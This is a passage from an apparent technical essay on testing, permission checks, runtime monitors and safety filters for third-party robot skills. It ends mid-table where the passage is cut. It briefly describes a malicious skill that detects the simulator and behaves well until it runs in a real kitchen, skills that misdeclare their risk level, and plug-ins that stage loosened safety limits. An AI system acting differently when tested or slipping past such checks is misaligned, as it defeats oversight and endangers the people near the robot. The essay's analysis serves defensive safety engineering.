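Removing a skill from the catalogue leaves it on every robot that already has it, so the store needs a way to disable installed copies, including on robots that are often offline. The store must also time this carefully, because deleting "Walking support" while someone is leaning on the robot could cause the fall that the store was trying to prevent.

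### A harmless file can command a harmful motion

The scanners in these studies look for things like password theft, hidden instructions and suspicious downloads. A robot skill can injure someone without containing any of these. A recorded motion contains no information about the room, so the same file can be harmless in one home and break someone's nose in another, even if it contains no malicious code or errors.

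Checking a robot skill against its surrounding project wouldn't help much. A tea-making project should tilt a kettle, so a comparison with its documentation would clear the skill even if it poured the water on someone's hand. Legitimate robot skills could also set off alarms meant for other software, because they turn on cameras, send commands to hardware and may contact a server.

Reviewers can test a phone app at their desks because it behaves much the same there as it does on a customer's phone. The outcome of a robot skill such as "Make tea" depends on the kettle, the height of the counter and who is in the room, so reviewers have to run it on a robot to see where the water goes.

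## Testing a skill at installation and at each update

A store can test how the "Make tea" skill pours on its own robot, but the owner's robot may have a different gripper, and the developer may later release a new version. Someone therefore has to test the skill again when the owner installs it and whenever the skill or the robot changes. A full test sequence has seven steps.

| Step | What happens with "Make tea" | A fault it can reveal |
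|---|---|---|
| Provenance and signature | The robot checks who signed the package and which hardware the test record covers | Nobody has tested the skill with this gripper |
| Simulation | The skill makes hundreds of cups in virtual kitchens | The arm hits an open cupboard door |
| Trials on the target body | The robot pours cold water | The kettle slips in the gripper |
| Shadow run | The new version proposes commands from live camera images while the old version makes the tea | The new version can't see the family's glass kettle |
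| Limited activation | The new version makes lukewarm tea while an adult watches | A small early mistake leaves the arm in a position from which it can't pour |
| Monitoring | The host runtime counts spills, retries and stops | Spills increase as the fingertips wear |
| Rollback | The robot returns to the last version that passed | The old version no longer works with the robot's new software |

A newly installed skill has no older version to run alongside. It could propose commands while a person makes the tea, or go straight from trials to limited activation.

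### What the signed record should contain

The provenance check that Jena and colleagues propose requires a reproducible test record as well as a skill's origin and training data. Making such a record takes care, because details that affect the results are easy to leave out. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) reran the published simulation tests of OpenVLA, an openly available robot network. On one set of tasks it succeeded 68% of the time. Setting up the random scenes as OpenVLA's developers had raised this to 78%, and using the same version of the simulator raised it to 88%. The original OpenVLA paper mentions neither setting.

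The record also has to describe the robot. *Physical AI* recommends a release manifest that lists the network weights, the processing of camera images, the units of the movement commands, the controller code and settings, the motor firmware and the supported hardware revisions. The manifest also links each robot to its own calibration data, because two cameras with the same part number may point in slightly different directions. A test result then applies to that whole configuration.

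No single party can vouch for all of this, so the developer could sign the skill, the robot maker could sign the description of the robot, and whoever ran the tests could sign the results for the two together. These signatures would stop a developer from presenting an old version's test results as a new version's.

### Simulated kitchens and real ones

Simulation is the cheapest way to find a collision and carries no risk of injury, but its success rates are often higher than those on a real robot. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared matching trials in simulation and on a real arm. Every network did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The robot succeeded only in simulation in 57 pairs of trials, and only in reality in 10. One network put an object in a bin in all nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one,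 so the robot knocked it out of place more easily. The "Make tea" skill could have the same problem with an empty paper cup.

Skills written as code also perform worse on real robots than in simulation. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), Code-as-Policies succeeded 50.0% of the time in simulation and 25.6% on a real robot. Foong and colleagues' robot hand learned nine ways to grasp a block, which all worked about equally well in simulation but varied widely on the real hand. Grasps with more stable contact lost less performance on the real hand, but a store that tested only in simulation would have had no reason to prefer them.

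A skill's success rate can be lower in simulation than in reality, although *SO-101 Bench* treats the simulated rate as an upper bound. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a network that stacked dishes in every real trial had a success rate of only 34% in simulation. Networks that did better in simulation still tended to do better in reality, so simulation may be more useful for comparing two versions of a skill than for promising a success rate. A tester can check the simulator by running the current version of "Make tea" in it. If that version works in real kitchens but fails in the virtual one, the simulator is probably at fault.

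A success rate also does not measure how the robot moved. Real trials in *RoboDojo* (2026) showed jerky and unsafe movements that simulation scores did not fully capture.

### Why a pass on one robot does not carry to another

Even two robots of the same model can behave differently. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 50 demonstrations of a real Franka arm lifting a box onto a desk. The network succeeded in 98% of trials on that arm and 18% on another arm of the same model. The researchers attribute such differences to wear, manufacturing variation and setup details such as cable tension.

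Replaying the commands from a motion recorded on the first arm produced a position error of 6.3 mm on that arm and 32.6 mm on the second. The larger error is enough for a kettle to miss a small cup. The commands specified how far to move at each step, so errors could add up. A package that stores joint positions would probably drift less.

Differences between models are usually larger, and they affect a skill in several ways:

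- **Reach.** A longer gripper puts the fingertips in a different place when the arm is in the same position. One industrial gripper tested by Hwang and colleagues was 42 mm longer than the original.
- **Mass and strength.** Han and Niranjani (2026), in *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance*, ran a pretrained network on a simulated KUKA arm. It succeeded in 87.5% of trials with a full-strength wrist and 36.3% with the wrist motors at a quarter of their strength. A full kettle can cause a similar problem, because the same command may move a loaded arm less.
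- **Grip.** Fingers of another shape touch the handle in different places, and the right force for a steel kettle may crush a paper cup.
- **Sensors.** A camera mounted a few centimetres away gives the network images unlike those in its training data.

Hwang and colleagues tested in simulation how changing the gripper affected five networks. With the gripper used in training, the networks succeeded in 96 to 116 of 120 trials. With three new industrial grippers, no network succeeded in more than 30. The new grippers were capable of the task, since each lifted the bowl when the researchers scripted the movement.

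To find the cause, the researchers changed the gripper's appearance and its physical properties separately. Two networks succeeded in only 0 and 2 of 100 trials when the old gripper looked like a new one, but in 43 and 35 when the new gripper looked like the old one. Two other networks had more trouble with the physical change. A robot maker therefore can't publish one list of harmless hardware changes for all skills, because a change that disrupts one network may hardly affect another.

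Success on one new arm also does not predict success on the next. In simulated tests in *PointPilot* (2026), the X-VLA network pressed a bell in 99% of trials on the kind of robot it was trained on, 97% on a second robot and 1% on a third. An average can hide such differences. In *PACER* (2026), a study of robots that take products apart, the best version succeeded in 44 of 50 trials (88%) on one hardware setup and 30 of 50 (60%) on another, for an overall score of 74%.

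Skills can be made more portable. Lee and colleagues trained their network to predict how far the gripper should move, and used a small program to work out which command would produce that movement on a particular arm. The program calibrates itself from random movements in less than a minute. It raised success on the second Franka arm from 18% to 84%. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) reports that general-purpose networks scored close to zero on five unfamiliar simulated arms, while a network using the positions of objects relative to the gripper averaged 80.2%.

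An 84% success rate is still poor for boiling water, so the owner's robot needs its own trials. Few owners would sit through 300 of them, but ten pours of cold water would reveal a gross mismatch. A skill that succeeds 18% of the time has about one chance in 28 million of succeeding ten times in a row, while one that succeeds 84% of the time would do so about one time in six. A short installation test can show that a skill doesn't suit the robot, but it can't establish that scalds will be rare. Under the 3/n rule, that would take far more trials.

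### Governed Capability Evolution

The most detailed test of an update procedure for robot skills is by Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*. Their system treats a new version as a candidate and applies four checks before it can control the robot:

1. **Interface.** Can the planner still call the skill? The check compares inputs, outputs, preconditions and dependencies.
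2. **Policy.** Do the robot's existing rules cover everything the new version might do, including any new permissions it requests?
3. **Behavior.** How does the new version compare with the old one in success, time, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries?
4. **Recovery.** If the new version fails, can the robot detect this, stop safely and go back?

In the researchers' example, an update to a grasping skill increases the grip force by 40% and removes an alignment check. The new version succeeds more often, and its force stays below the robot's limit, so the host runtime would allow every grasp. The behavior check would detect the rise in anomalies from 5% to 18% of runs, and the recovery check would detect that rollback had relied on the removed alignment check.

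Testing stops for a version that fails the interface check. A version that fails the policy check is rejected or sent to human review, and one that fails the behavior check stays in testing. If recovery looks fragile, the robot may activate the version only if it is ready to roll it back. Versions that pass go through a sandbox (an isolated simulation with added noise and delays), a shadow run, limited activation and monitoring.

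The researchers tested the system on a simulated arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. They wrote 18 harmless updates and 24 with planted faults. The initial checks accepted all the harmless updates and blocked 18 of the faulty ones. The other six fell just inside the thresholds, and the paper reports that later steps caught them. All 18 rejections came from the interface, policy and behavior checks, so the experiment provides little evidence that the recovery check can block a bad update.

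The main experiment had six rounds of updates, repeated with 15 random seeds. It compared a robot that never updated, one that installed every update immediately and one that used the checks.

| Final round | No updates | Unchecked updates | Checked updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

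An activation is unsafe if the version led to unsafe behavior after the robot activated it. The 60% figure has a standard deviation of 49 points, as expected if nine of the 15 runs ended with an unsafe version. The difference from zero is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but its size is uncertain because there were so few runs. The 95% interval for the reduction is 33 to 87 points.

On average, unchecked updates raised success by 7.4 points compared with never updating, and checked updates raised it by 1.9 points, about a quarter as much. These averages don't support Qin and colleagues' claim that the checks preserve most of the benefit of updating. However, the gap between checked and unchecked updates was not statistically significant (p = 0.094), so the true loss from checking could be smaller. Never updating also produced no unsafe activations, so an owner who is happy with "Make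 tea" might reasonably leave it alone.

The shadow runs caught problems that the sandbox had missed, including every case of unstable retrying. These made up 40% of all the problems the two steps found. Nobody knows how many problems escaped both steps, so the share of the sandbox's misses that the shadow runs caught can't be calculated.

Shadow runs are harder with a physical robot than with a website, where a company can send some visitors to the new version. Two versions of "Make tea" can't both move the same arm, so Qin and colleagues run the new version in a parallel simulator. Without a simulator, the robot could still compare the two versions' first commands. But once the old version has picked up the kettle, the camera can't show what would have happened if the new version had reached for it differently.

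Rollback restored safe operation in 79.8% of attempts according to the paper's abstract and 79.6% according to its results. After an update was active, the researchers introduced sensor noise, slow motors, unfamiliar object positions or all three, and made 48 rollback attempts in each of five runs.

### From the simulated arm to a home

All of these results come from simulation, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes rollback look too easy. Their simulator can restore an earlier state instantly. A real robot may be holding a full kettle over someone's cup when monitoring detects a problem, and it has to put the kettle down before changing versions. *Physical AI* recommends restoring the whole earlier configuration, checking the calibration and running a physical acceptance test before the robot returns to work.

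The rollback figure also counts only what happened after the failure. If "Make tea" scalds someone and the robot then reinstalls the previous version, the rollback counts as a success. For a robot, the number of people hurt before the rollback matters more, and the experiment has no equivalent measure. Limited activation protects people better because a spill of lukewarm water does no harm.

The experiment also did not include a hostile developer. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the faults to violate the four checks, and the faults were not disguised. The interface and policy checks rely heavily on a manifest that declares what the package needs, and a dishonest developer could leave something out. A malicious skill might also detect the simulator and behave well until it ran in a real kitchen. Store scanning might catch code that does this, but the same behavior would be much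 harder to find in a neural network.

The planted faults may also have been unusually easy to separate from good updates. When the researchers tightened all the thresholds by 10%, the initial checks blocked every faulty version and still accepted every harmless one. Real updates are unlikely to separate so cleanly. Loosening the original thresholds by 10% cut the share of faulty versions blocked from 75% to 37.5%. In a separate test with stricter rules for spaces shared with people, the system caught every faulty version, but the paper's explanation suggests that it also refused many harmless ones. It is unclear how many, because the results table lists a figure of 64% but labels it as false acceptances.

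### When a skill keeps learning

A skill that learns in the home can change every night without the version number or release date that a developer's update has, so someone has to decide which changes require new tests. Testing after every change would mean retesting "Make tea" when it had only stored where the family keeps the cups.

A skill still needs testing after it learns from experience, because learning can make it worse. When Han and Niranjani retrained their network on 56 of its own successful runs with the weak-wristed arm, its success rate fell from 42% to 29.5%. This was a single attempt in simulation with untuned settings, and a larger set of runs brought the rate back to 41.5%. Still, a household robot that learned only from its successes could plausibly get worse in the same way, and its owner would have no reason to expect it.

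It would be more sensible to require new tests when the robot's behavior could leave the range the testers covered than whenever a skill's file changes. The small program that Lee and colleagues used to adjust commands keeps changing its own numbers while the arm works, so that the arm still moves as intended when it picks up something heavy. Even an unchanged "Make tea" can start dropping cups when the gripper's fingertips wear smooth.

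For "Make tea", the developer could specify in advance what the skill may learn. If the testers tried kettle positions across the whole counter and pouring speeds from 10 to 30 ml per second, the skill could remember a new kettle position on that counter, or settle on 20 ml per second, without another test. It would need another test for a speed of 35 ml per second, a new tool, a new permission or a rewritten step in the program. This approach works well for code with a few adjustable numbers. A neural network has no comparable setting for pouring speed, and retraining can alter its response to a kettle that wasn't in the new data. Any change to its weights should therefore count as a new version unless a separate mechanism limits what the change can do.

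The robot should compare every candidate update with both the version it would replace and the last version that went through full testing. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, one faulty update raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, just below the threshold of 0.05, and passed the initial checks. Five such updates in a row would raise the rate by 0.20, but each could pass if the robot compared it only with the version it replaced.

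In the meantime, the robot could continue to use the approved version while a copy learned from the day's spills, and the copy would take over only after passing the tests. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a similar process for a humanoid robot. After each cycle of retraining, the researchers ran 100 trials per task with the objects in the same fixed positions to compare versions fairly. But those trials also supplied the training data for the next cycle, so later versions were tested on layouts they had learned from, and their scores may overstate how well they would do in a different kitchen. A home robot should keep some test layouts out of its training.

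Testing would then limit how fast a robot can learn. At ten cups a day, 300 trials take a month, so a household can't properly test a version that changes every night. Developers could instead collect experience from many homes, train one new version and test it before sending it to everyone. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) did something close to this with 96 robots. Because even robots of the same model differ, the researchers tested the result on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 trials per task on each. Under this approach, each version gets far more testing than one family could manage, but homes must share recordings of their kitchens, and the new version may handle a particular family's kettle worse than the old one did.

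## Permissions and safety limits enforced by the robot

A limit that the robot enforces can stay in force when a skill changes, whereas a test result applies to one version of a skill on one robot. Suppose every motor command passes through a check in the host runtime that limits the wrist to 0.2 m per second whenever the gripper holds a full kettle. The "Make tea" skill then can't exceed that speed, even if its developer was careless or malicious, or if the skill has since learned something unexpected. The robot maker can test this one check instead of the 19,900 pairs of skills in a catalogue of 200.

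This check works only if every motor command passes through it and no skill can alter it. The runtime must also measure speed correctly and detect that the kettle is full. Even then, the guarantee covers only harms that someone has written a rule to prevent.

### Permission checks in AEROS

Qin and colleagues based their update procedure on AEROS (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), their own design for robots with installable skills. Each robot has a single agent that keeps the memory, makes the plans and chooses the skills. Installable modules supply skills but have no goals of their own. A separate policy layer determines which actions are allowed.

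Each module declares the sensors, motors, communication channels and computing resources it needs, but the policy layer can still refuse access to any of them. An operator could let "Hand over" use the camera, arm and gripper but block its internet connection, without changing the skill. The same skill could also have stricter limits in a nursery than in a workshop.

When the agent calls a skill, the policy layer checks the operator's overrides, the module's declared permissions, and the skill's risk level and motors. In tests on a simulated robot arm, the layer made the right decision in all 1,800 checks, which covered 18 types of request repeated 100 times each. The invalid requests included calls to a skill that needed a blocked knife, a dumpling-making skill called from the table-cleaning module, and skills that didn't exist. Each check took less than 0.01 ms.

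Qin and colleagues describe this result as "deterministic by construction" because the layer applies fixed rules. Repeating a request 100 times therefore adds almost no evidence, and the 3/n rule for clean trials is not useful here. The experiment is in effect 18 tests of whether the programmers implemented their rules correctly. The researchers also designed the tasks themselves (making dumplings, cleaning a table and fetching an object). They have not yet tested the design on a physical robot or with many modules.

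The paper also argues that safety rules in the policy layer hold no matter which module supplies the skill, which makes safety "compositional and system-wide". This is true of a speed limit, because the layer can apply it to each command separately. The claim is consistent with Spera's theorem about combined skills, because each command can obey every rule while the commands together produce an outcome that no rule covers.

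### Monitoring a skill after it starts

The AEROS experiment checked requests to start a skill, but "Make tea" could start with valid permissions and begin to pour badly a minute later. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a monitor that checks the skill while it runs. Before a skill starts, the system can allow the request, modify it, deny it or refer it to a person. For example, it may approve a grasp at lower force and speed because people share the room. Once the skill starts, the monitor looks for excessive force or speed, repeated retries, failed steps, forbidden zones and people who come too close. It can pause or stop the skill, return the robot to a safe state, or ask a person to take over.

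The paper includes a proof that no request can reach the motors without passing the initial checks. But the proof assumes that the checks are the only route to the motors, so it does little more than restate the design. Unauthorized requests can also pass the checks. In simulation, 17 of 507 got through, for example when a registered skill ran in an environment where it had no permission to run. The system refused none of the 493 authorized requests. On average it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorized requests, the same rate as two simpler filters with the same rules.

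Like the update checks, the permissions and safety limits rely on the developer's manifest, which includes the skill's risk level. If the developer of "Make tea" enters "low", the runtime may enforce the wrong rule even when it works as designed.

Once skills were running, the monitor detected 61.3% of violations. It detected 73.5% of excessive speeds but only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. The second figure reflects the simulation's settings, not how well a robot can detect people. Each of the four simulated environments had a sensitivity between 0.3 and 0.9, which the simulation used as the probability of detecting a violation. The monitor looked for people only in the environment that the robot shared with them, which made up a quarter of the trials and apparently had a sensitivity of 0.9. The expected detection rate was therefore 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5%. Similarly, the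 average sensitivity was 60%, close to the overall result of 61.3%.

When the researchers set the sensitivity to 1 everywhere, detection rose to 96.4%. They say they chose lower settings to avoid false alarms, but their comparison of settings doesn't include false alarms, so a robot maker can't use it to choose a setting for a real kitchen.

The system can also require a person's approval for risky skills. In the simulation, it blocked every such request that lacked approval. The simulation generated approvals at random instead of asking people, so it tests whether the system waits for an answer, not whether people give good ones.

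The checks are unlikely to be too slow for practical use. The initial checks took less than a microsecond in 99% of cases. Qin and colleagues expect communication between programs on a real robot to add 0.1 to 0.5 ms per call, while an arm typically updates its movements every 1 to 10 ms.

### A safety filter near a wall

A permission check can refuse a whole skill, but it's often enough to slow the robot down. A safety filter changes a command as little as necessary to keep an invariant. One way to build such a filter is with a control barrier function, a number h that measures the remaining safety margin and must never fall below zero. In its simplest form, the rule in Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, is

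dh/dt ≥ −a × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and a is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. When the margin is large, the robot may reduce it quickly. As the margin shrinks, the permitted rate of reduction shrinks too, and at h = 0 the robot may not reduce the margin any further.

Suppose the home robot must stay at least 0.1 m from a wall. Then the margin h is its distance from the wall minus 0.1 m. If the robot drives straight at the wall with speed v, then dh/dt = −v. With a = 2 per second, the rule becomes v ≤ 2h. A skill requests a constant 0.5 m per second.

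| Distance from wall | Margin h | Highest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.35 m | 0.25 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.11 m | 0.01 m | 0.02 m/s | 0.02 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter does not change the command until the robot is 0.35 m from the wall, then slows the robot smoothly. One second later the margin is 3.4 cm, and after another second it is about 0.5 cm. In theory, the margin never reaches zero. The filter works the same way whether the command came from a recorded motion, a program or a neural network.

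This calculation assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. To follow the rule from 0.5 m/s, it must initially slow down at 1 m/s². If a heavily loaded robot can manage only 0.4 m/s², it needs 31 cm to stop but has a margin of 25 cm. It would stop about 6 cm inside the forbidden zone, 4 cm from the wall. Reducing a to 0.8 would solve the problem, because the robot would start slowing down with a margin of 62.5 cm. Cohen and colleagues give an extended rule for systems whose commands don't set the speed directly, but acknowledge that their results don't account for limits on the inputs, such as maximum braking force.

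People are harder to avoid than walls because they move. Suppose the margin is 0.3 m and someone walks towards the robot at 1 m per second. The rule with a = 2 lets the gap close at no more than 0.6 m per second, so the robot must back away at 0.4 m per second, which it can't do if there is a wall behind it.

Commercial robot arms already have limits that work in a similar way. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* describes limits on stopping time and stopping distance. The arm keeps its speed low enough that it can always stop within them. An engineer still has to choose suitable limits for each installation.

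Limits on movement are especially useful for networks that turn camera images directly into motor commands. Qin and colleagues note that their permission checks may not suit such networks, because there may be no separate skill calls to check. The runtime can still limit how fast the gripper moves and where it goes.

### Switching to a simpler controller

When a small correction isn't enough, the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001, lets a simple, well-tested controller take over from a more capable one that nobody has fully verified. A third component monitors the robot and switches controllers before the robot reaches a state from which the simple controller can't recover.

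For "Make tea", the complex controller might be a neural network. The simple controller could be a short program that levels the kettle, lowers it to the counter and lets go. The robot maker would have to verify this program and the switch between the two controllers, but not the network.

The switch has to act early enough for the simple controller to stop the robot. Suppose the robot is carrying a kettle towards a wall at 0.5 m per second, and the simple controller can brake at 0.4 m/s². The robot needs 31 cm to stop. If the switch checks the robot's state ten times a second, the robot can travel another 5 cm between checks. The switch therefore has to act while the robot is still at least 36 cm from the wall, because any later, even a flawless simple controller would brake too late.

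Simplex interrupts the task completely, whereas a filter may only slow it down. The simple controller also needs a safe action for every situation in which it could take over, and stopping isn't always safe. If the robot freezes with the kettle tilted, the water keeps pouring. If it stops abruptly during "Walking support", the person holding on may fall.

Industrial arms usually stop when they exceed a safety limit. According to Universal Robots, exceeding a limit triggers a Category 0 stop, which cuts power to the motors. This makes sense for an arm that might crush someone, but a home robot would often need to put something down first. The same problem arises when the checking software fails. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* describes a system that halts everything if its checks stop working, and acknowledges that halting can itself cause a failure when timing matters.

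### Can a plug-in change the limits?

The Danish company Universal Robots makes robot arms that can work near people. Other companies can extend these arms with plug-ins called URCaps, much as third parties supply skills for a home robot. Universal Robots' documents give some idea of how well a robot maker can keep plug-ins from changing safety limits.

The ordinary programming interface seems to keep plug-ins away from safety settings. Universal Robots' *URCap* overview from 2022 explains that plug-ins can add settings pages, program steps, toolbars and background programs that run in the robot's operating system. It doesn't mention access to safety settings. In the company's forum thread *Configurable safety output types API*, a developer asked whether a URCap could read or set certain safety outputs. The reply is awkwardly worded but apparently means that plug-ins had no access to any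 safety settings through the Java interface. Users in another thread, *Can you set security boundaries dynamically*, report that changing a safety setting requires a password and a restart of the arm.

A plug-in can still prepare a change to the safety settings. Ayers, in *Apply Beacon Safety Settings in PolyScope X*, explains that installing or updating Beacon, a URCap from Hirebotics, may adjust the safety settings loaded on the robot. The robot then detects that the loaded settings differ from those in force and reports a fault, which Universal Robots lists as C203, "PolyScope detected a mismatch between the shown and (to be) applied safety parameters." To clear the fault, a person has to unlock the safety menu, apply the new settings and confirm them.

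Requiring a person to confirm the change is a safeguard, because the plug-in can't put its new limits into force alone. But as with a permission prompt on a phone, an operator who wants to get back to work may tap "Apply" without checking what changed. Ayers lists nine steps for clearing the fault, and none tells the operator to compare the old limits with the new ones. The company's other help page, Ayers' *Troubleshooting C203A0 Safety Settings Mismatch Fault*, describes the fault as expected and tells users to accept the new settings. The password may not slow anyone down either, since Universal Robots' *Unlock Safety Settings* publishes the default one.

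A home robot could make this decision easier by showing exactly what would change, such as "maximum arm speed near people: 0.25 m/s → 0.5 m/s". The robot maker could also let skills tighten a limit but never loosen it. The "Make tea" skill could then request a lower wrist speed for a full kettle without needing the owner's approval.

Universal Robots also connects plug-ins more directly to the safety system. The error messages in its *C355 Safety API* mention a "Safety URCap" and values for tool speed and stopping distance, and show that the robot checks the plug-in's identity and whether its configuration matches the installed one. These checks should make it harder for an ordinary plug-in to pass as an approved one. The messages don't show who may build a Safety URCap or whether it can loosen a limit.

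Background programs are another possible route around the checks. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-10290* (2020), an entry in a public list of security flaws, warned that URCaps ran without permission restrictions and that a malicious one could compromise the system. Universal Robots may have changed this since. In March 2026, the company's *Safety Notice* (2026) reported that its own testing had found communication services running on some robots even though the screen showed them as disabled. The notice doesn't show that a plug-in could use these services to change a safety limit. However, a robot maker can't be sure that every command passes through one check if its list of running services is inaccurate.

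### A scalding cup within every limit

Suppose the home robot has none of these weaknesses, and a two-year-old asks for the tea. "Hand over" has permission to use the arm and gripper. It picks up the cup with a gentle grip, moves it at 0.1 m per second, stops smoothly in front of the child and lets go. The robot has given the child a cup of tea at 80 °C while keeping every joint speed and force within its limit.

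The limits in Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* cover quantities such as tool orientation, speed, force, momentum, power and stopping distance. An orientation limit could keep the cup upright, but none of the others would help here. A rule against moving close to people would protect the child, but it would also stop "Hand over" from giving anything to anyone.

A robot needs a program that interprets the scene if it is to refuse to hand hot tea to a child who is too young to hold it, while still allowing other handovers. Such a program can use facts that a speed limit ignores, but it is more likely to be wrong, because the robot can measure its joint speeds directly but must infer whether a person is old enough.

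Results for systems that judge whether a robot's plan is dangerous vary widely. Qin and colleagues cite RoboGuard, which checks a language model's plans before a robot carries them out. It reduced the share of unsafe plans executed from 92% to below 2.5%. They also cite SafeAgentBench, a test in which the most cautious robot planner refused only 10% of hazardous tasks. These figures come from different tests, so RoboGuard's extra check may not explain the whole gap, but they suggest that a robot maker shouldn't rely on the planner alone to notice danger.

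Even a rate of 2.5% would let through one unsafe plan in 40. RoboGuard also checks the plan before the robot starts, so it could approve a handover to an adult and miss a child who grabs the cup on the way. The runtime would have to check the scene again just before the gripper opens.

False alarms matter too. Suppose a family has 20 handovers a day, or 600 a month, and one a month is dangerous. A scene monitor catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 2% of the safe ones. The family would get about 12 false alarms a month and might switch the monitor off. If a thousand such families left it on, it would still miss about 50 dangerous handovers a month.

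If a sensor measured the temperature of the tea, the runtime could refuse to release anything above 45 °C into a person's hand and have the robot put it on a high counter instead. The robot would still have to tell a hand from a counter, but it would no longer have to guess anyone's age. Adults would have to fetch their tea from the counter, which is inconvenient for most people and may be impossible for someone who needs "Walking support".

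## When the constraints of different skills conflict

Someone who needs "Walking support" to get to the counter may also want the robot to carry the tea back. "Walking support" requires the robot to stay within 0.4 m of the person. "Make tea" may require the robot to keep at least 1 m away from people while it carries hot liquid. Both rules are sensible, but no distance satisfies both, so the robot has to break one of them.

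Software engineers call this a feature interaction, meaning unplanned behavior that arises when independently developed functions run together. Telephone companies met the problem decades ago. Call waiting and call forwarding, for example, can both try to handle a call that arrives while the line is busy. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) divides the problem into detecting a conflict and resolving it. How hard each part is depends on the kind of conflict.

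Contradictory rules are the easiest to detect. If both developers state their distances in their contracts, the host runtime can compare 0.4 m with 1 m when the owner installs the second skill. The rules clash only when the robot carries something hot while supporting someone. The robot maker can forbid that combination, so the robot would have to put the cup down before offering its arm.

Skills can also compete for an arm or a camera. Suppose "Make tea" needs both arms for the kettle and the cup, and "Hand over" needs both for a tray. The runtime can assign each arm to one skill at a time, but if each skill holds one arm while waiting for the other, neither can continue. The runtime can prevent this deadlock by making a skill request all the arms it needs at once. A camera is easier to share because several skills can use the same image. If they need different views, the camera can alternate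 between the kettle and the person's feet. An arm can't alternate between skills as easily because it would have to put down the full kettle each time.

The detector used by Chu and colleagues would catch this competition, because it flags two features whenever their commands affect the same part of the surroundings. It would probably miss the case where the robot hands scalding tea to a toddler, because "Make tea" finishes before "Hand over" starts.

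### A person behind and a shelf ahead

Some constraints conflict only when the robot runs out of room. Suppose the skill "Make tea" requires the robot to keep a kettle in one hand away from people, while "Hand over" requires it to keep a glass vase in the other hand away from furniture. A person approaches from behind at 0.5 m per second, and there is a shelf straight ahead. The robot moves forward at speed u.

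Let g₁ be the distance to the person minus the clearance that "Make tea" requires, and let g₂ be the equivalent margin for the shelf. Moving forward increases the first margin and reduces the second, so g₁ changes at a rate of u − 0.5 and g₂ at a rate of −u. Each skill has a safety filter like the one that slowed the robot near a wall, here with a = 1 per second. The filters require

u ≥ 0.5 − g₁ and u ≤ g₂

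A speed can satisfy both only if 0.5 − g₁ ≤ g₂, so g₁ + g₂ must be at least 0.5 m. The table shows a robot that starts with both margins at 0.5 m and moves forward at 0.25 m per second.

| Time | Each margin | Person filter requires | Shelf filter allows | Permitted speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.50 m | at least 0 m/s | at most 0.50 m/s | 0 to 0.50 m/s |
| 0.8 s | 0.30 m | at least 0.20 m/s | at most 0.30 m/s | 0.20 to 0.30 m/s |
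| 1.0 s | 0.25 m | at least 0.25 m/s | at most 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s only |
| 1.2 s | 0.20 m | at least 0.30 m/s | at most 0.20 m/s | none |

After 1.2 seconds, the robot still has 20 cm to spare on each side, but no speed satisfies both filters. Driving faster or slower wouldn't have helped, because the sum of the margins changes by (u − 0.5) − u = −0.5 m per second at any speed. After two seconds the sum reaches zero, and from then on the robot breaks at least one limit.

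A larger value of a delays the disagreement but doesn't prevent it. With a = 2, the filters stay compatible until the margins add up to 0.25 m, which is half a second before the space runs out instead of a full second. The disagreement is therefore a useful warning, and it comes earlier when a is smaller. In the time that remains, the robot could move sideways or ask the person to stop.

This conflict is hard to find in advance. The contracts don't contradict each other, because many positions in the kitchen satisfy both, and tests in an open room would also pass.

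### When filters are sure to agree

Cohen and colleagues proved that in any state of the system where their assumptions hold, some command satisfies every filter at once. Their theorem covers quantities that each have a fixed lower and upper limit, such as a drone's height and tilt.

A robot between two walls illustrates the reason. Let y be its position, u its velocity, L the lower limit and U the upper limit. The filters require u ≥ −a(y − L) and u ≤ a(U − y). The range of permitted velocities has width a(U − L), which is positive wherever the robot is. If the limits are 2 m apart and a = 1, the range is 2 m per second wide.

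If a person replaces the rear wall and walks forward at 0.5 m per second, the lower limit moves and the width of the range becomes a(U − L) − 0.5. With a = 1, the width is negative when the limits are less than 0.5 m apart, which is the conflict in the table. The theorem assumes fixed limits, so it doesn't apply here.

It also requires a separate control input for each quantity being limited. The drone in the paper's simulation has two inputs, thrust and turning force. The filters kept its height and tilt within limits even when the controller aimed for points outside them. But Cohen and colleagues note that limiting its height and horizontal position together would be difficult, because the drone has to tilt to move sideways, which uses one of the two inputs. A home robot has more motors, but a skill that limits the positions of the base, the cup and the camera could still use up its independent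 controls.

The proof does not account for how hard the robot can brake, and it uses the same value of a for both limits in a pair. Developers working independently are unlikely to choose the same value, so the host runtime would have to set it.

### Deciding which rule gives way

When two filters' constraints conflict, the robot needs a way to choose between them. At 1.2 seconds in the example, the person filter requires at least 0.30 m/s and the shelf filter allows at most 0.20 m/s. The weights and preferences below are invented.

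| Method | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all: the robot obeys "Make tea" and ignores "Hand over" | 0.50 m/s | The person gets no closer, but the robot heads for the shelf at full speed |
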